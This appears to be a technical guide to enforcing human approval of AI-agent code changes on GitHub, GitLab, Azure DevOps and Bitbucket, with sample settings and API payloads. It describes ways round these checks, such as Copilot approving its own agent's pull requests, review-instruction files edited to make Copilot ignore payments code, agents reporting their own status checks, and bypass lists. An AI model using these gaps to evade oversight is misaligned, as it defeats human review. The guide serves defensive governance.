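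GitLab administrators can use the source branch only to waive a policy. For example, they could write a strict policy for `main` and exempt branches whose names begin with `human/`. This offers little protection, because an agent that can create branches could also choose such a name.

GitLab can also apply a policy only to merge requests that contain unsigned commits. If employees always sign their commits and agents don't, this works much like a rule for machine authors. A person who forgets to sign only triggers an extra review. A more serious problem is that GitLab may sign commits that an agent makes through the GitLab API, so the stricter policy wouldn't apply to them.

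### Using a status check instead

A status check is more flexible because a company can write its own conditions. On GitHub, for example, an app could work like this:

1. It looks for machine accounts among the pull request author, the commit authors and the accounts that pushed.
2. If it finds one, it identifies the requester from the best record available, such as the audit log.
3. It counts approvals from people, leaving out the requester and anyone who contributed a commit.
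4. It reports failure until enough people from the right teams have approved.

The app has to repeat this after every push and review. It should also fail when it can't identify an account, because otherwise an unfamiliar agent would be subject to the weaker rule meant for people.

GitHub lets any person or integration with write permission set the result of a status check, so an agent with that permission could report that its own change had passed. To prevent this, the administrator has to select the company's app as the check's only accepted source.

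Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a ready-made GitHub check that counts approvals according to a policy file, which can set how many people must approve changes to each path. When several rules apply, the check uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the default branch, so an agent can't weaken the rules for its own pull request by editing the file there. The policy can also let Claude approve some changes, so a company that wants human approval for certain paths has to rule out Claude's approval for them.

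Azure DevOps accepts results from outside services through its status interface, and an administrator can require them for merging. GitLab supports external status checks, and Bitbucket's custom merge checks can serve the same purpose.

### Applying the stricter rule to everyone

No status check can detect an agent that leaves no trace, as in Case 4. For a sensitive folder such as payments, it is simpler and safer to require approval from both teams for every change, whoever wrote it, because the company then doesn't have to detect agents. Human authors have to wait for an extra review, but only when they change those files.

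The same approach works for many scheduled agents. The nightly library update in Case 3, for example, usually changes a few predictable files, such as `package-lock.json` in a JavaScript project. GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps can require two approvals from one team for changes to those files. An employee who updates a library by hand would need the same two approvals, which seems reasonable because the new code comes from outside the company either way.

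GitLab's policies can also depend on what a change contains. An administrator can require the security team's approval only when a scanner finds a new critical vulnerability, so the team doesn't have to review every change an agent makes. But a scanner won't detect that the agent has paid a refund to the wrong customer, so this policy should supplement the payments rule, not replace it.

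## Machine accounts as approvers and as exceptions to the rules

A rule that requires the security team to approve changes to payments code protects that code only if a person gives the approval. A machine account can weaken this or any other approval rule if the platform counts the account's approval or an administrator has exempted the account from the rule. An auditor can see on the pull request which account approved it, but an exempt account that pushes straight to the main branch leaves no pull request to inspect.

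| Platform | Can a machine account's approval count? | How can an administrator exempt a machine account? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes, though Copilot's counts only if an administrator allows it | Add it to a ruleset's bypass list |
| GitLab | Probably, if the approval rule makes the account eligible | List it as an exception in an approval policy |
| Azure DevOps | Unclear; one user couldn't add a managed identity as a reviewer | Give it permission to bypass policies |
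| Bitbucket Cloud | Unclear for the total; probably not as a default reviewer's approval | Let it push directly to the branch |

### Copilot's counted approvals on GitHub

Every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which has no effect on merging. The counted approvals that administrators have been able to allow since September 2026 are a separate option. GitHub offers it as a public preview, and administrators control it at three levels:

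- An enterprise administrator can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
- An organisation administrator can turn it on for all repositories or only some, leave the choice to repository administrators, or turn it off.
- A repository administrator can turn it on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when somebody pushes new commits, "just like a human reviewer's". For human reviewers this depends on a setting that is off by default, so an administrator who leaves it off should test whether new commits cancel Copilot's approval.

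The German trade article *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a required-approval rule counts approvals without checking whether a second person has looked at the change. If a company's contracts or certifications promise review by "a second person", it could break that promise while every pull request still meets the rule. Cornelißen advises asking the auditor before turning the option on. OpenSSF's baseline explicitly asks for a human approval.

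### Can Copilot approve its own pull requests?

Copilot code review can probably approve pull requests that Copilot's coding agent wrote. Neither GitHub's announcement nor its two guides to Copilot code review excludes them. GitHub's ban on self-approval applies when the author and reviewer are the same account. According to GitHub, the agent opens pull requests as @copilot, while programs request reviews from `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. If these are separate accounts, as the names suggest, the ban doesn't apply. Cursor's staff relied on the same distinction between accounts when they suggested a second identity to a customer whose bot couldn't approve its own work.

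GitHub also expects Copilot to review what the agent writes. GitHub used to run only a limited automatic review on the agent's pull requests, but now runs the full review.

This matters most in Case 1. Because Ana asked Copilot for the billing fix, GitHub doesn't count her approval and shows her a message that another reviewer must approve. If Copilot can be that reviewer, Ana can merge the fix without involving a second person, so the rule for requesters no longer protects anything.

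Copilot could also approve code that came from its own suggestions. If it comments on a developer's pull request and the developer clicks "Fix with Copilot", the coding agent can commit the fix to the same pull request. If the repository has automatic reviews for new pushes, Copilot then reviews the result.

An administrator can settle the question by turning on approvals in a test repository, asking Copilot for a trivial change and requesting its review. Copilot might withhold approval for an unrelated reason, so the administrator should also submit the same change under a person's name for comparison. Until then, it is safer to assume that the approval counts. The settings GitHub describes apply by repository and file path, not by author, so a company can't use them to accept Copilot's approval of people's changes but reject its approval of its own changes.

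### Which files Copilot should not approve

Whoever opens a pull request can influence Copilot's review of it. GitHub says Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, not from the branch that will receive the change. This lets people test new instructions before merging them. But a dishonest developer who changes refund code could also add an instruction in the same pull request telling Copilot to ignore that code.

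The instructions can be in several files, including `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`. An administrator should leave these files out of the paths that Copilot may approve, and can require a team's approval for changes to them. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a repository administrator can also turn off custom instructions for reviews.

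Copilot doesn't review dependency files, such as `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`, which list the outside libraries a project uses. It also skips logs and SVG images. This is a problem for the nightly library update in Case 3, which may change only dependency files. Cornelißen notes that it's unclear from GitHub's documentation whether Copilot would approve such a pull request anyway, and suggests testing one that changes only `package.json`. Copilot's overview comment lists the files it skipped under "Files not reviewed".

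Cornelißen would let Copilot approve documentation, tests and translations, but not authentication code, payments code or dependency files. Ana's company could start from the same list. I would hesitate to include tests, though, because a weakened test can let a faulty change through later.

The administrator should then open a pull request that changes both a help page and `payments/refunds.py`, and confirm that Copilot's approval doesn't count for it.

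### Other machine approvers on GitHub

Turning off Copilot's approvals doesn't guarantee that a person approves each change. Anthropic warns that an approving review from Claude can satisfy a branch rule that requires one approval. A Claude Approvals policy that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. If the policy also requires no human reviewers, a bot's pull request can merge before anyone has looked at it. An administrator can prevent Claude from approving unreviewed changes by making its approval depend on Anthropic's separate Code Review passing.

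Requiring two approvals is also less useful once a machine can give one of them. If another company's bot opened the pull request, Ana can probably give one approval and Copilot the other. If Copilot and Claude can both approve, there may be no person involved.

Requiring a team's approval is more reliable. GitHub counts only approvals from the team's members, so Copilot's approval shouldn't satisfy the requirement. The company has to keep machine accounts out of the team, including ordinary user accounts that programs log in to.

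In November 2026, GitHub added API fields that identify Copilot's reviews. An auditor can use them in a script to list the pull requests that met the approval rule only because of Copilot. To find approvals from other machine accounts, the auditor needs the company's own inventory of those accounts, because a bot with an ordinary user account looks like an employee.

### GitLab: a bot in every approval rule

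An approval rule in GitLab lists the users or groups that may approve. A service account is a kind of user, so an administrator can probably add one to the rule.

Platform One, the US Defense Department's software development platform, similarly requires every approval rule in a manifest project to list an account called `sast_bot` as an approver, according to its *Merge Request Approval Rules for Manifest Projects*. SAST stands for static application security testing, which scans code for weaknesses without running it. If the bot is missing from the rules, projects that rely on the manifest project can't update its version tags when they deploy to staging or make a release. Platform One doesn't specify whether `sast_bot` is a service account or an ordinary user account.

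Listing the bot makes it eligible to approve changes but doesn't make its approval mandatory. It is presumably listed so that it can approve routine tag updates, but the same approval rule also covers every other change in the project. If each rule requires one approval, the bot could also satisfy all of them with a single approval, like a person who belongs to two approving teams. Platform One asks for this listing only in manifest projects. A company that copies the arrangement should likewise keep the bot out of the rules for projects that contain source code.

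A machine account may also be able to approve changes even if no one has listed it as an approver. GitLab's own agents have service accounts with the Developer role, which is enough to approve when a rule has too few assigned approvers. An administrator can check for this by looking for such rules and having an agent try to approve a colleague's merge request.

### Azure DevOps: trouble adding a managed identity

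Mathiasen wanted a managed identity to approve Azure DevOps pull requests automatically, but couldn't add it as a reviewer. Mathiasen then tried to work around this by having the identity vote on behalf of its team. Mathiasen asked about both on Microsoft's forum, but nobody had answered.

The error that one user reported in January 2025 concerned a vote on somebody else's behalf, so Azure DevOps might still let a machine identity vote in its own name. An administrator should test this through the API with each kind of machine identity the company uses, and check whether the vote reduces the number of approvals still needed.

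Copilot's reviewer is also available for Azure Repos. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos (public preview)* (2026), a branch policy can start a review automatically when somebody creates a pull request. Requiring a review to run doesn't mean its result counts as an approval. The announcement doesn't mention votes, and GitHub describes Copilot's counted approvals only for its own required-approval rule. Administrators should treat the reviews as advice and check whether the first one changes the approval count.

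### Bitbucket: approvals from an access token

Bitbucket Cloud accepts an approval that a program submits with an access token, but may not count it towards every merge check. Kalinga (2026), in *How to add a app-user as a default reviewer?*, described a pipeline that approved pull requests this way. Bitbucket showed the approval as coming from the app user "auto-approval-token". The repository required one approval from a default reviewer, but Kalinga couldn't find a way to add this app user as one.

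Another forum member replied that default reviewers are generally ordinary users or groups, so the check might not accept the token's approval. They suggested using a real service account with access to the repository instead. Kalinga doubted that this account could approve through the API, and the missing Bitbucket permissions for service accounts' API tokens support that doubt.

A check for approvals from default reviewers therefore probably protects better against token approvals than a check for a total number of approvals. It won't keep out a bot that uses an ordinary user account, because an administrator can add that account to the default reviewer list like any employee's. The company should test whether a token's approval counts towards the total before relying on the total-number check.

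### Exemptions on GitHub

A GitHub ruleset has a bypass list, which can include roles, teams, GitHub Apps and Copilot's coding agent. GitHub began allowing the agent on the list because the agent was automatically disabled in repositories with a rule it couldn't meet, such as one requiring signed commits. The agent now signs its commits, so an administrator who exempted it because of a signing rule can remove the exemption.

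An exemption covers the whole ruleset. If a ruleset requires an approval and a certain commit message format, exempting Copilot from the format rule also exempts it from the approval rule. Administrators should use a separate ruleset for any rule that an agent can't meet, and keep machine accounts off the bypass list of the ruleset that requires approvals.

The "Restrict updates" rule makes this mistake easy, because it allows only accounts on the bypass list to push to a branch. A company may want only its release bot to update a release branch, but still want people to approve the changes. If the administrator puts both rules in one ruleset, the bot has to be on the bypass list to update the branch, and the approval rule then doesn't apply to it.

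According to GitHub, since November 2026 Copilot has also not automatically reviewed changes from accounts on the bypass list of a rule that requests its reviews. A bot exempt from a ruleset that requires human approval and requests Copilot reviews could therefore merge a change that neither a person nor Copilot has reviewed.

### GitLab's exceptions for service accounts and tokens

GitLab 18.2 introduced exceptions to merge request approval policies for service accounts, bot users and access tokens. *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* lists mirroring, automated version updates and changelog generation among the intended uses. An exempt account can push directly to a protected branch while the restrictions on people remain. GitLab describes giving these accounts only the permissions they need and limiting their tokens to specific projects and branches.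 GitLab also logs each use of an exception.

GitLab's *Security policy bypass_settings ignored for service accounts when evaluating approval rules* describes a customer problem in version 18.3.2. An exempt service account could push to a protected branch, but its merge requests still showed "Approval required". The account belonged to Renovate, a bot that updates libraries, and its updates had to wait for a person to approve them.

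This fault errs on the side of caution, but it encourages the worse practice of pushing directly to the protected branch. The bot can use the exemption only that way, so there is no merge request where people can see the diff or discuss the change.

The fix requested in the bug report would let merge requests from an exempt account merge without approval. The exemption would then depend on who opened the merge request, so if Ben added a commit to the bot's branch, as in Case 2, his code might also be merged without approval. After an upgrade, an administrator should have the exempt account open a merge request, add a commit from a person's account and check whether GitLab requires approval. The administrator can find the accounts to test by searching the policy files for `bypass_settings`.

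### Bypass permissions on Azure DevOps and branch permissions on Bitbucket

Azure DevOps has one permission to bypass policies when completing (merging) a pull request and another to bypass them when pushing. The first lets an account merge a pull request that lacks the required votes, and the second lets it push directly to a branch that normally requires a pull request. Administrators can grant either permission to a group, so an audit has to cover every group a machine identity belongs to as well as its direct permissions.

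On Bitbucket Cloud, the main setting to check is who can push directly to the main branch, because merge checks apply only to pull requests and an access token with push permission can bypass them. Administrators can name the token in the branch's push and merge rules. An automation that only merges approved pull requests should have permission to merge but not to push.

### Which automations should be exempt?

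Mirroring has the strongest case for an exemption. If a reviewer has already approved a commit in one repository, a second approval adds little when a program copies the identical commit to another. This holds only if the original repository's rules are at least as strict as the destination's. Otherwise, developers could get around the destination's rules by committing to the original repository.

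Version bumps, which change a version number after a release, are small and predictable but not always harmless. A version tag in a deployment file can determine which build customers receive, so an account that can change the tag without approval might be able to deploy a build that nobody has approved. The company should also control which builds the tag can refer to.

Exempting library updates is harder to justify because they bring in code from outside the company, and Cornelißen warns that attackers use dependency files to reach a company through its suppliers. But Cornelißen also describes a bot that opens thirty updates a week until somebody approves them without reading them. It might be more honest to exempt minor updates that pass the tests than to record such approvals. A person should still approve updates to the billing software, where a bad library could misdirect payments.

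A general coding agent shouldn't share an account with any of these automations, because the platforms exempt accounts rather than tasks. If `billing-agent` is exempt so that it can change version numbers at night, it is also exempt when Ana asks it to rewrite the refund code during the day. Limiting the exemption to one project or branch doesn't help if both jobs use that branch. The agent also wouldn't qualify as one of SLSA's trusted robots.

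### Separate accounts for writing, reviewing and exempt work

Automation that is exempt from approval rules should use a separate account for each job. GitLab's approach of granting minimum permissions and narrowly scoped tokens works only if the account doesn't also need broad access for something else.

Using separate accounts to write and review code makes the record clearer, but on GitHub it also bypasses the ban on self-approval without adding an independent reviewer. A company that does this should therefore either stop the reviewing account's approval from counting or require a person's approval as well.

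## Who can change the rules and which paid plans enforce them

An account that can edit an approval rule can get around it without an exemption. If Ana administers the billing repository, she can lower the number of required approvals to zero, merge her agent's change and raise the number again. In Case 4, an agent working under her login may be able to do the same. A company can prevent this by setting the rule at a level where Ana has no administrative rights, if the platform has such a level and the company's plan includes it.

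| Platform | Levels, from highest to lowest | Who can edit the rules | What can a lower level change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Enterprise, organization, repository | Administrators at each level; in a repository, also people with a suitable custom role | It can add stricter rules |
| GitLab | Instance, top-level group, project, merge request | Instance administrators, group Owners, project Maintainers and, by default, users working on a merge request | Anything that a higher level hasn't locked |
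| Azure DevOps | Project, repository, branch | Project Administrators and people with the "Edit policies" permission | It can add policies, but inherited ones still apply |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Repository, with separate rules for each branch or branch pattern | Repository administrators | Nothing, because the repository's own settings decide |

### GitLab: how settings cascade and lock

An instance is one installation of GitLab. A company that runs GitLab on its own servers administers the whole instance, while customers of GitLab.com share an instance that GitLab runs. An instance contains top-level groups, which hold subgroups and projects.

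According to GitLab, a setting made for the instance locks the same setting in every group and project. GitLab's *Merge request approvals*, written for version 17.6, lists three approval settings that an instance administrator can lock this way. They prevent authors from approving, committers from approving, and people from editing approval rules in projects and merge requests. In that version, they are in the Admin area under "Push rules".

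A top-level GitLab group can force its approval settings on for its projects, but not off. If the group turns on "Prevent approvals by users who add commits", Maintainers in its projects can't turn it off. If the group leaves it off, each project's Maintainers decide, so an auditor who finds it off in the group still has to check every project.

### GitLab: overrides in a single merge request

By default, users can change a project's approval rules for an individual merge request. Suppose the billing project requires an approval from Carla's security team. Ana starts an agent with composite identity, then edits the rule in the resulting merge request to require no approval. The project's settings page still shows the security rule, which still applies to every other merge request.

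An administrator can stop this by turning on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests" for a project or a top-level group. GitLab then updates all open merge requests to enforce the project's rules, so a merge request that was ready under an edited rule may need another approval. Turning the setting off again doesn't change open merge requests.

The setting leaves a larger gap because it protects only the rules in each merge request. Maintainers can still go into the project's settings and edit the list those rules come from. If Ana is a Maintainer, she can delete the security rule from the list, merge the change and put the rule back. Only the instance setting "Prevent editing approval rules in projects and merge requests" stops this.

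This disadvantages GitLab.com customers, who can't change instance settings. They can limit the Maintainer role to people who don't need it to get their own work merged, which is difficult in a small team. They can also use an approval policy if their plan includes policies and Maintainers can't edit the policy file.

GitLab's own agents are less of a concern than the people who use them. A flow never has more than a Developer's permissions, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the project's approval rules. But editing the rules for a single merge request may not require the Maintainer role, so a company that allows such edits should test whether its agents can make them.

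Locking the list for the whole instance also creates work, since Maintainers can no longer update approvers when people join or leave. Naming groups instead of individuals in the rules avoids most of this work, because a group's membership can change without anyone editing the rule.

### GitHub: rulesets at three levels

GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that anyone with admin access to a repository, or with a custom role that includes the "edit repository rules" permission, can create, edit and delete its rulesets. They can also set a ruleset's status to "Disabled" instead of deleting it, which is easier to reverse but also easier to forget.

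An organization ruleset can cover many repositories. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, administrators edit and delete it in the organization's settings. Ana therefore can't switch it off with only admin access to the billing repository.

Ana can't weaken it with a ruleset of her own either. Rulesets have no order of priority. GitHub combines all the rulesets that target a branch and applies the strictest version of each rule where they differ. In GitHub's example, a ruleset requires three reviews and an older branch protection rule requires two, so a pull request needs three. If the organization requires two approvals and Ana adds a repository ruleset that requires none, her pull requests still need two. A team with more sensitive code can require three without involving the organization's administrators.

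GitHub allows up to 75 rulesets in a repository and another 75 across an organization. Companies with several organizations can set rules for all of them at the enterprise level.

Anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, so an auditor doesn't need administrative rights to check them. Only administrators can view the older branch protection settings.

GitHub's Team plan includes organization rulesets. GitHub (2025) announced in June of that year that Team customers could configure and enforce rulesets across an organization. Its documentation is inconsistent about this, as one sentence in the introduction to rulesets includes the Team plan, while a later one directs readers to Enterprise. Enterprise-level rulesets still require GitHub Enterprise, as do rules on commit metadata, including the one that rejects commits based on the author's email address.

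GitHub includes required reviewers, protected branches and code owners free for public repositories. For private repositories, these features require a paid plan, either Pro for personal accounts or Team or higher for organizations. An organization on the free plan can't enforce approvals in its private repositories, although colleagues can still review each other's pull requests voluntarily.

### Azure DevOps: policies across a project

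To edit branch policies in Azure DevOps, a person must belong to the Project Administrators group or have the "Edit policies" permission for the repository. Microsoft says that once a branch has a required policy, nobody can delete the branch and every change to it needs a pull request, so administrators don't have to set up the separate block on direct pushes that Bitbucket requires.

Azure DevOps stores policies by project, and each policy has a scope, which is a short text naming the repositories and branches it covers. Microsoft's *Optimizing Git policy management at scale* (2026) gives these two forms:

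```
2c938d1f6e6f458d816484fc51e7cf74:refs/heads/main
*:refs/heads/releases/*
```

The first line covers the main branch of the repository identified by the long number. The second covers every branch whose name begins with `releases/`, in every repository in the project. Policies from several scopes can cover the same branch, and all of them apply. A repository policy that requires one approval shouldn't lower a project-wide requirement of two, but this is worth testing.

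A project-wide policy is the better choice for rules that agents' users must not change, because someone who can edit policies in only one repository presumably can't change it. Developers who are Project Administrators still can, so an audit should start with that group's members.

Each project stores its own policies, so a company with code in twelve projects has to create the same policy twelve times. Microsoft acknowledges that project-wide policies only partly solve the maintenance problem when repositories are spread across many projects and organizations.

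### Bitbucket: a check that warns and a check that blocks

On Bitbucket Cloud, an administrator can set a minimum number of approvals on any plan, but without Premium, Bitbucket only warns users when a pull request has too few. It blocks the merge only if the workspace has Premium and an administrator has also selected "Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks".

The option is under "Branch restrictions" in the repository's settings, on the "Merge settings" tab. Atlassian's staff described it in reply to *Inquiry about Preventing Self-Merge for Authors* (shivam, 2025), a question from someone who was evaluating Premium and wanted to stop authors from merging their own pull requests. Bitbucket had no such feature on any plan, although Atlassian had an open request for it. With Premium, Ana can still merge her own pull request, but only after enough other people have approved it, which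 is usually sufficient for segregation of duties.

These instructions apply to one repository at a time, and any administrator of the repository can clear the option. A company with many Bitbucket repositories should therefore avoid making most developers administrators. An agent's access token shouldn't have administrative permission either.

### The lowest plan that enforces each rule

| Platform | Required approvals | Excluding the author | Excluding committers or the last pusher | Approval from a named team |
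|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, private repositories | Team, or Pro for a personal account | Team, or Pro for a personal account | Team, or Pro for a personal account | Team |
| GitHub, public repositories | Free | Free | Free | Free, if an organization owns the repository |
| GitLab | Premium | Premium | Premium | Premium |
| Azure DevOps | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Premium | Premium | No built-in rule | Premium, for one team only |

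The next table compares what these plans cost for an organization with private code. The GitHub price is from April 2026 and the others are from November 2026. All are list prices in US dollars, before tax.

| Plan | Price per user per month | 10 users, per month | 50 users, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Team | $4 | $40 | $200 |
| Azure DevOps Basic | First 5 users free, then $6 | $30 | $270 |
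| Bitbucket Premium | $8 | $80 | $400 |
| GitLab Premium | $29, billed annually | $290 | $1,450 |

Azure DevOps is the cheapest for fewer than 15 users, and GitHub is cheaper above that. GitHub Enterprise costs $21 per user. GitHub's *Try the Copilot-powered platform* lists prices for the first 12 months, so a buyer should ask about renewal prices.

Atlassian's *Plans & pricing* lists Bitbucket as free for up to five users and $3.65 per user on the Standard plan. Neither plan blocks merges that lack the required approvals. A company that upgrades from Standard only to enforce approvals pays an extra $4.35 per user, which is more than the full price of GitHub Team.

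GitLab doesn't list a price for Ultimate, the plan above Premium. Premium costs over seven times as much as GitHub Team, but it includes much more than approval rules, and a company that already builds and tests its software with GitLab would have to replace those features too if it switched. The price difference matters more to a company on GitLab's free plan that would upgrade mainly for the approval rules.

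A team may also pay for more users than it has developers. According to Microsoft's *Pricing for Azure DevOps*, people with free Stakeholder access can't use Azure Repos, so a compliance officer who has to approve pull requests needs a Basic licence. Machine identities need a licence too, so giving three agents separate identities may add three users to the bill. At $6 each, that is a small price for knowing which agent opened a pull request. On Bitbucket, an agent with an ordinary account should also count as a user, but an access token probably doesn't.

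Visual Studio subscribers can use Azure DevOps at no extra cost, as can GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers who manage their users through Entra ID.

An organization may need a higher plan for access to records even when a lower plan enforces its approval rules. GitHub lists programmatic access to the audit log as an Enterprise feature, so a status check that uses the log to look up who asked an agent to make a change would need Enterprise, although the approval rule works on the Team plan.

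### Why settings drift

Even if every existing repository has the right rules, someone may relax a rule during an emergency and forget to restore it, or create a new repository without any rules. This gradual divergence between the settings a company chose and those in force is called configuration drift.

Microsoft automatically checks its hundreds of thousands of repositories for drift. In the company's April 2026 account, engineer Azat Galiev gives an example of a setting that people easily get wrong, the one that controls what happens to approvals when somebody pushes more changes to an approved pull request.

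Microsoft runs an internal service that handles one repository at a time:

1. It works out the target state, meaning the policies that the repository should have.
2. It reads the policies that are actually in force.
3. If the two differ, it creates, updates or deletes policies until they match.

Large departments set their own targets, so Microsoft Gaming may have different rules from the AI department. Organizations, projects and repositories can have overrides, and production code can have stricter rules than experiments. Galiev's example target is that every production branch must require approval from at least one or two human reviewers. Comparing a branch's settings with that target can confirm how many approvals are required, but not that humans gave them.

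The second step used to be slow because Azure DevOps had no way to request every policy that applied to one repository and its branches. The service had to download all the policies in the project and discard most of them. In projects with thousands of repositories and hundreds of thousands of policies, a single request could return hundreds of megabytes. Microsoft added an option, `refName=~all`, that returns only the policies for one repository. The total time the service's requests took fell from 1,000–3,000 hours a day to 100–150. Customers of the cloud version can also use the option, and Microsoft planned to include it in the next major release of Azure DevOps Server.

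### What a drift check should read

A company with thirty repositories can do the same job with a short nightly script. The main difficulty is working out which rules are in force, because each platform can display a rule that looks correct but doesn't block anything.

| Platform | What the check should read | A setting that looks right but doesn't protect the branch |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Rulesets from every level, branch protection rules, each ruleset's status and its bypass list | A ruleset with the status "Disabled" |
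| GitLab | Instance and group settings, the project's settings and rule list, CODEOWNERS, and the rules in each open merge request | A project rule that someone has overridden in a merge request |
| Azure DevOps | Every policy that applies to the branch, including inherited ones | A policy that is on but optional |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Branch restrictions and default reviewers in each repository, and the workspace's plan | A minimum number of approvals without the option that prevents the merge |

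Azure DevOps has two ways to request policies. The older one returns only policies whose scope exactly matches the request, so a script that uses it can wrongly report that a branch is unprotected. For example, a request for `releases/v1` in one repository omits a project-wide policy for `releases/*`. The newer request, whose URL contains `/git/policy/`, includes inherited policies. The command-line tool also filters branches by exact match, so an administrator should check whether it shows inherited policies before using it for an audit.

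A script should also check whether each Azure DevOps policy is enabled and whether it is blocking. Microsoft's sample list for a main branch contains two policies named "Required reviewers". One is blocking but not enabled, and the other is enabled but not blocking, so neither would stop a merge. A script that only looked for the name would wrongly report that the branch was safe.

On GitLab, checking projects every night isn't enough if people can edit approval rules in individual merge requests. Such an edit affects only that merge request, which may be merged or closed before the check runs. It's easier to prevent these edits than to look for them.

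Administrators on every platform can create the same timing problem. If Ana switches off a rule at 10:00, merges at 10:05 and then switches the rule back on, a nightly comparison won't show the change. The company needs a record of changes to the rules as well as a copy of the current rules.

A service that corrects repository settings, as Microsoft's does, needs permission to edit policies in every repository. Anyone who can change its target settings can therefore weaken the rules everywhere, and the service will undo any administrator's attempt to restore them. A smaller company may prefer a script that can only read settings and report differences from the target. In either case, changes to the target settings should require approval from people who don't use agents on the repositories they cover.

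## Setting up and testing one policy on all four platforms

Suppose Ana's company requires at least one independent approval for every agent-authored change to the main branch, and any later commit cancels earlier approvals. No platform has a single setting for this policy, so an administrator has to combine several. On most platforms, even the strictest combination lets some changes through without an independent approval.

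The second half of the policy needs a small change first. GitLab keeps an approval when a new commit leaves the diff unchanged, and GitHub usually does too, so neither can cancel approvals after every new commit. The company should write "any later commit that changes the diff", which all four platforms can enforce. This weakens the policy only slightly, because the reviewer has already seen the same diff.

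The settings below apply to everyone who changes the main branch, since none of the platforms can limit them to agents.

### GitHub

The administrator creates a ruleset for `main`, sets its status to active and requires a pull request with one approval. Two more options cancel stale approvals and require someone other than the last pusher to approve. A program can do all of this by sending the following to `POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/rulesets`:

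```json
{
  "name": "One independent approval",
  "target": "branch",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "bypass_actors": [],
  "conditions": {
    "ref_name": { "include": ["refs/heads/main"], "exclude": [] }
  },
  "rules": [{
    "type": "pull_request",
    "parameters": {
      "required_approving_review_count": 1,
      "dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push": true,
      "require_last_push_approval": true,
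      "require_code_owner_review": false,
      "required_review_thread_resolution": false
    }
  }]
}
```

GitHub requires all five parameters in the request, including the two that this policy leaves disabled. The request needs a token with write access to the repository's administration settings, and an agent should never have such a token.

The `bypass_actors` list is deliberately empty so that nobody is exempt from the ruleset. GitHub's sample request exempts a team, and a longer sample for a tool called Safe Settings, on the documentation site Mintlify, exempts the organization's administrators. Anyone who adapts either sample should delete those entries. Even an entry with the narrower mode `pull_request`, which limits the bypass to pull requests, lets the account merge a pull request without an approval.

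The `enforcement` field also accepts `evaluate`, which lets administrators test a ruleset without blocking anything. `GET /repos/OWNER/REPO/rules/branches/main` returns the active rules for `main` from every level and leaves out rulesets that are disabled or in evaluate mode. The request needs only read access to the repository's metadata. Administrators have to check exemptions in the ruleset itself.

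Copilot's counted approvals must stay off, because the policy asks for a person.

### GitLab

Most of the settings are under Settings > Merge requests, in the approvals section:

1. Add an approval rule for `main` that requires one approval.
2. Leave "Prevent approval by merge request creator" selected. The API field is `merge_requests_author_approval`, and it should be `false`.
3. Select "Prevent approvals by users who add commits". The API field is `merge_requests_disable_committers_approval`, and it should be `true`.
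4. Select "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests".
5. Leave "Remove all approvals" selected, so that new changes cancel earlier approvals.
6. In the branch's protection settings, let nobody push directly to `main`.

The two API fields work in opposite directions, which is easy to get wrong in a script. Setting the author field to `true` lets authors approve their own merge requests, but setting the committer field to `true` stops committers from approving. GitLab gives the committer field no database default, so an audit script should treat a missing value as `false`.

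Agents that the company builds also need composite identity, or Ana's approval will count. The service account must have `composite_identity_enforced` set to `true`, and the OAuth application that issues its tokens must allow the scope `user:*`. Neither can be set in the web interface. In its example, GitLab sets the first in the Rails console, a command line on the GitLab server. GitLab.com customers can't use that console, so they should find out how to enable composite identity before building an agent that depends on it.

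### Azure DevOps

On the Branches page, the administrator opens the branch policies for `main`, turns on "Require a minimum number of reviewers" and sets the minimum to one. The administrator leaves "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" off and turns on "Prohibit the most recent pusher from approving their own changes". Under "When new changes are pushed", the administrator selects "Reset all approval votes".

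This command covers everything except the last-pusher option:

```
az repos policy approver-count create \
  --repository-id REPOSITORY-ID --branch main \
  --minimum-approver-count 1 \
  --creator-vote-counts false \
  --reset-on-source-push true \
  --allow-downvotes false \
  --blocking true --enabled true
```

The missing option does have a name in the REST interface. InSpark's *Set-AzDoBranchPolicyMinimalApproval*, which documents a PowerShell command for creating these policies, lists the fields in the resulting policy. They include `blockLastPusherVote` and, for the stricter option, `requireVoteOnEachIteration`. An administrator can put either field in a file:

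```json
{
  "type": { "id": "fa4e907d-c16b-4a4c-9dfa-4906e5d171dd" },
  "isBlocking": true,
  "isEnabled": true,
  "settings": {
    "scope": [{
      "matchKind": "exact",
      "refName": "refs/heads/main",
      "repositoryId": "REPOSITORY-ID"
    }],
    "blockLastPusherVote": true,
    "resetOnSourcePush": true,
    "creatorVoteCounts": false,
    "allowDownvotes": false,
    "minimumApproverCount": 1
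  }
}
```

According to Microsoft's *az repos policy*, a more general command creates a policy from such a file, so the command line can probably reach the last-pusher option after all:

```
az repos policy create --project PROJECT --config policy.json
```

These commands don't work with Azure DevOps Server, so a company that runs its own server has to use the website or send the file to the REST interface.

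The long ID identifies this as a minimum-reviewers policy in Azure DevOps. Copying the ID is safer than typing it, because the ID for merge strategies differs by only three characters in the list of policy types that Houwing retrieved from an account (*Configuring standard policies for all repositories in Azure Repos*). To find field names, Houwing sets a policy on the website and then reads its JSON through the REST interface, which is a good way to confirm `blockLastPusherVote` before using it across many repositories.

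Published samples are risky here too. The approval-count sample in Microsoft's *Configurations* sets `isBlocking` to `false`, which makes the policy optional. It also sets `repositoryId` to `null`, which applies the policy to every repository in the project, even if the user only meant to test it. A sample on Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers share guides, requires one approval and counts the creator's vote, so the creator can satisfy it alone. InSpark's command also counts the creator's vote by default, although its help text describes the parameter that controls this as "Block self approval".

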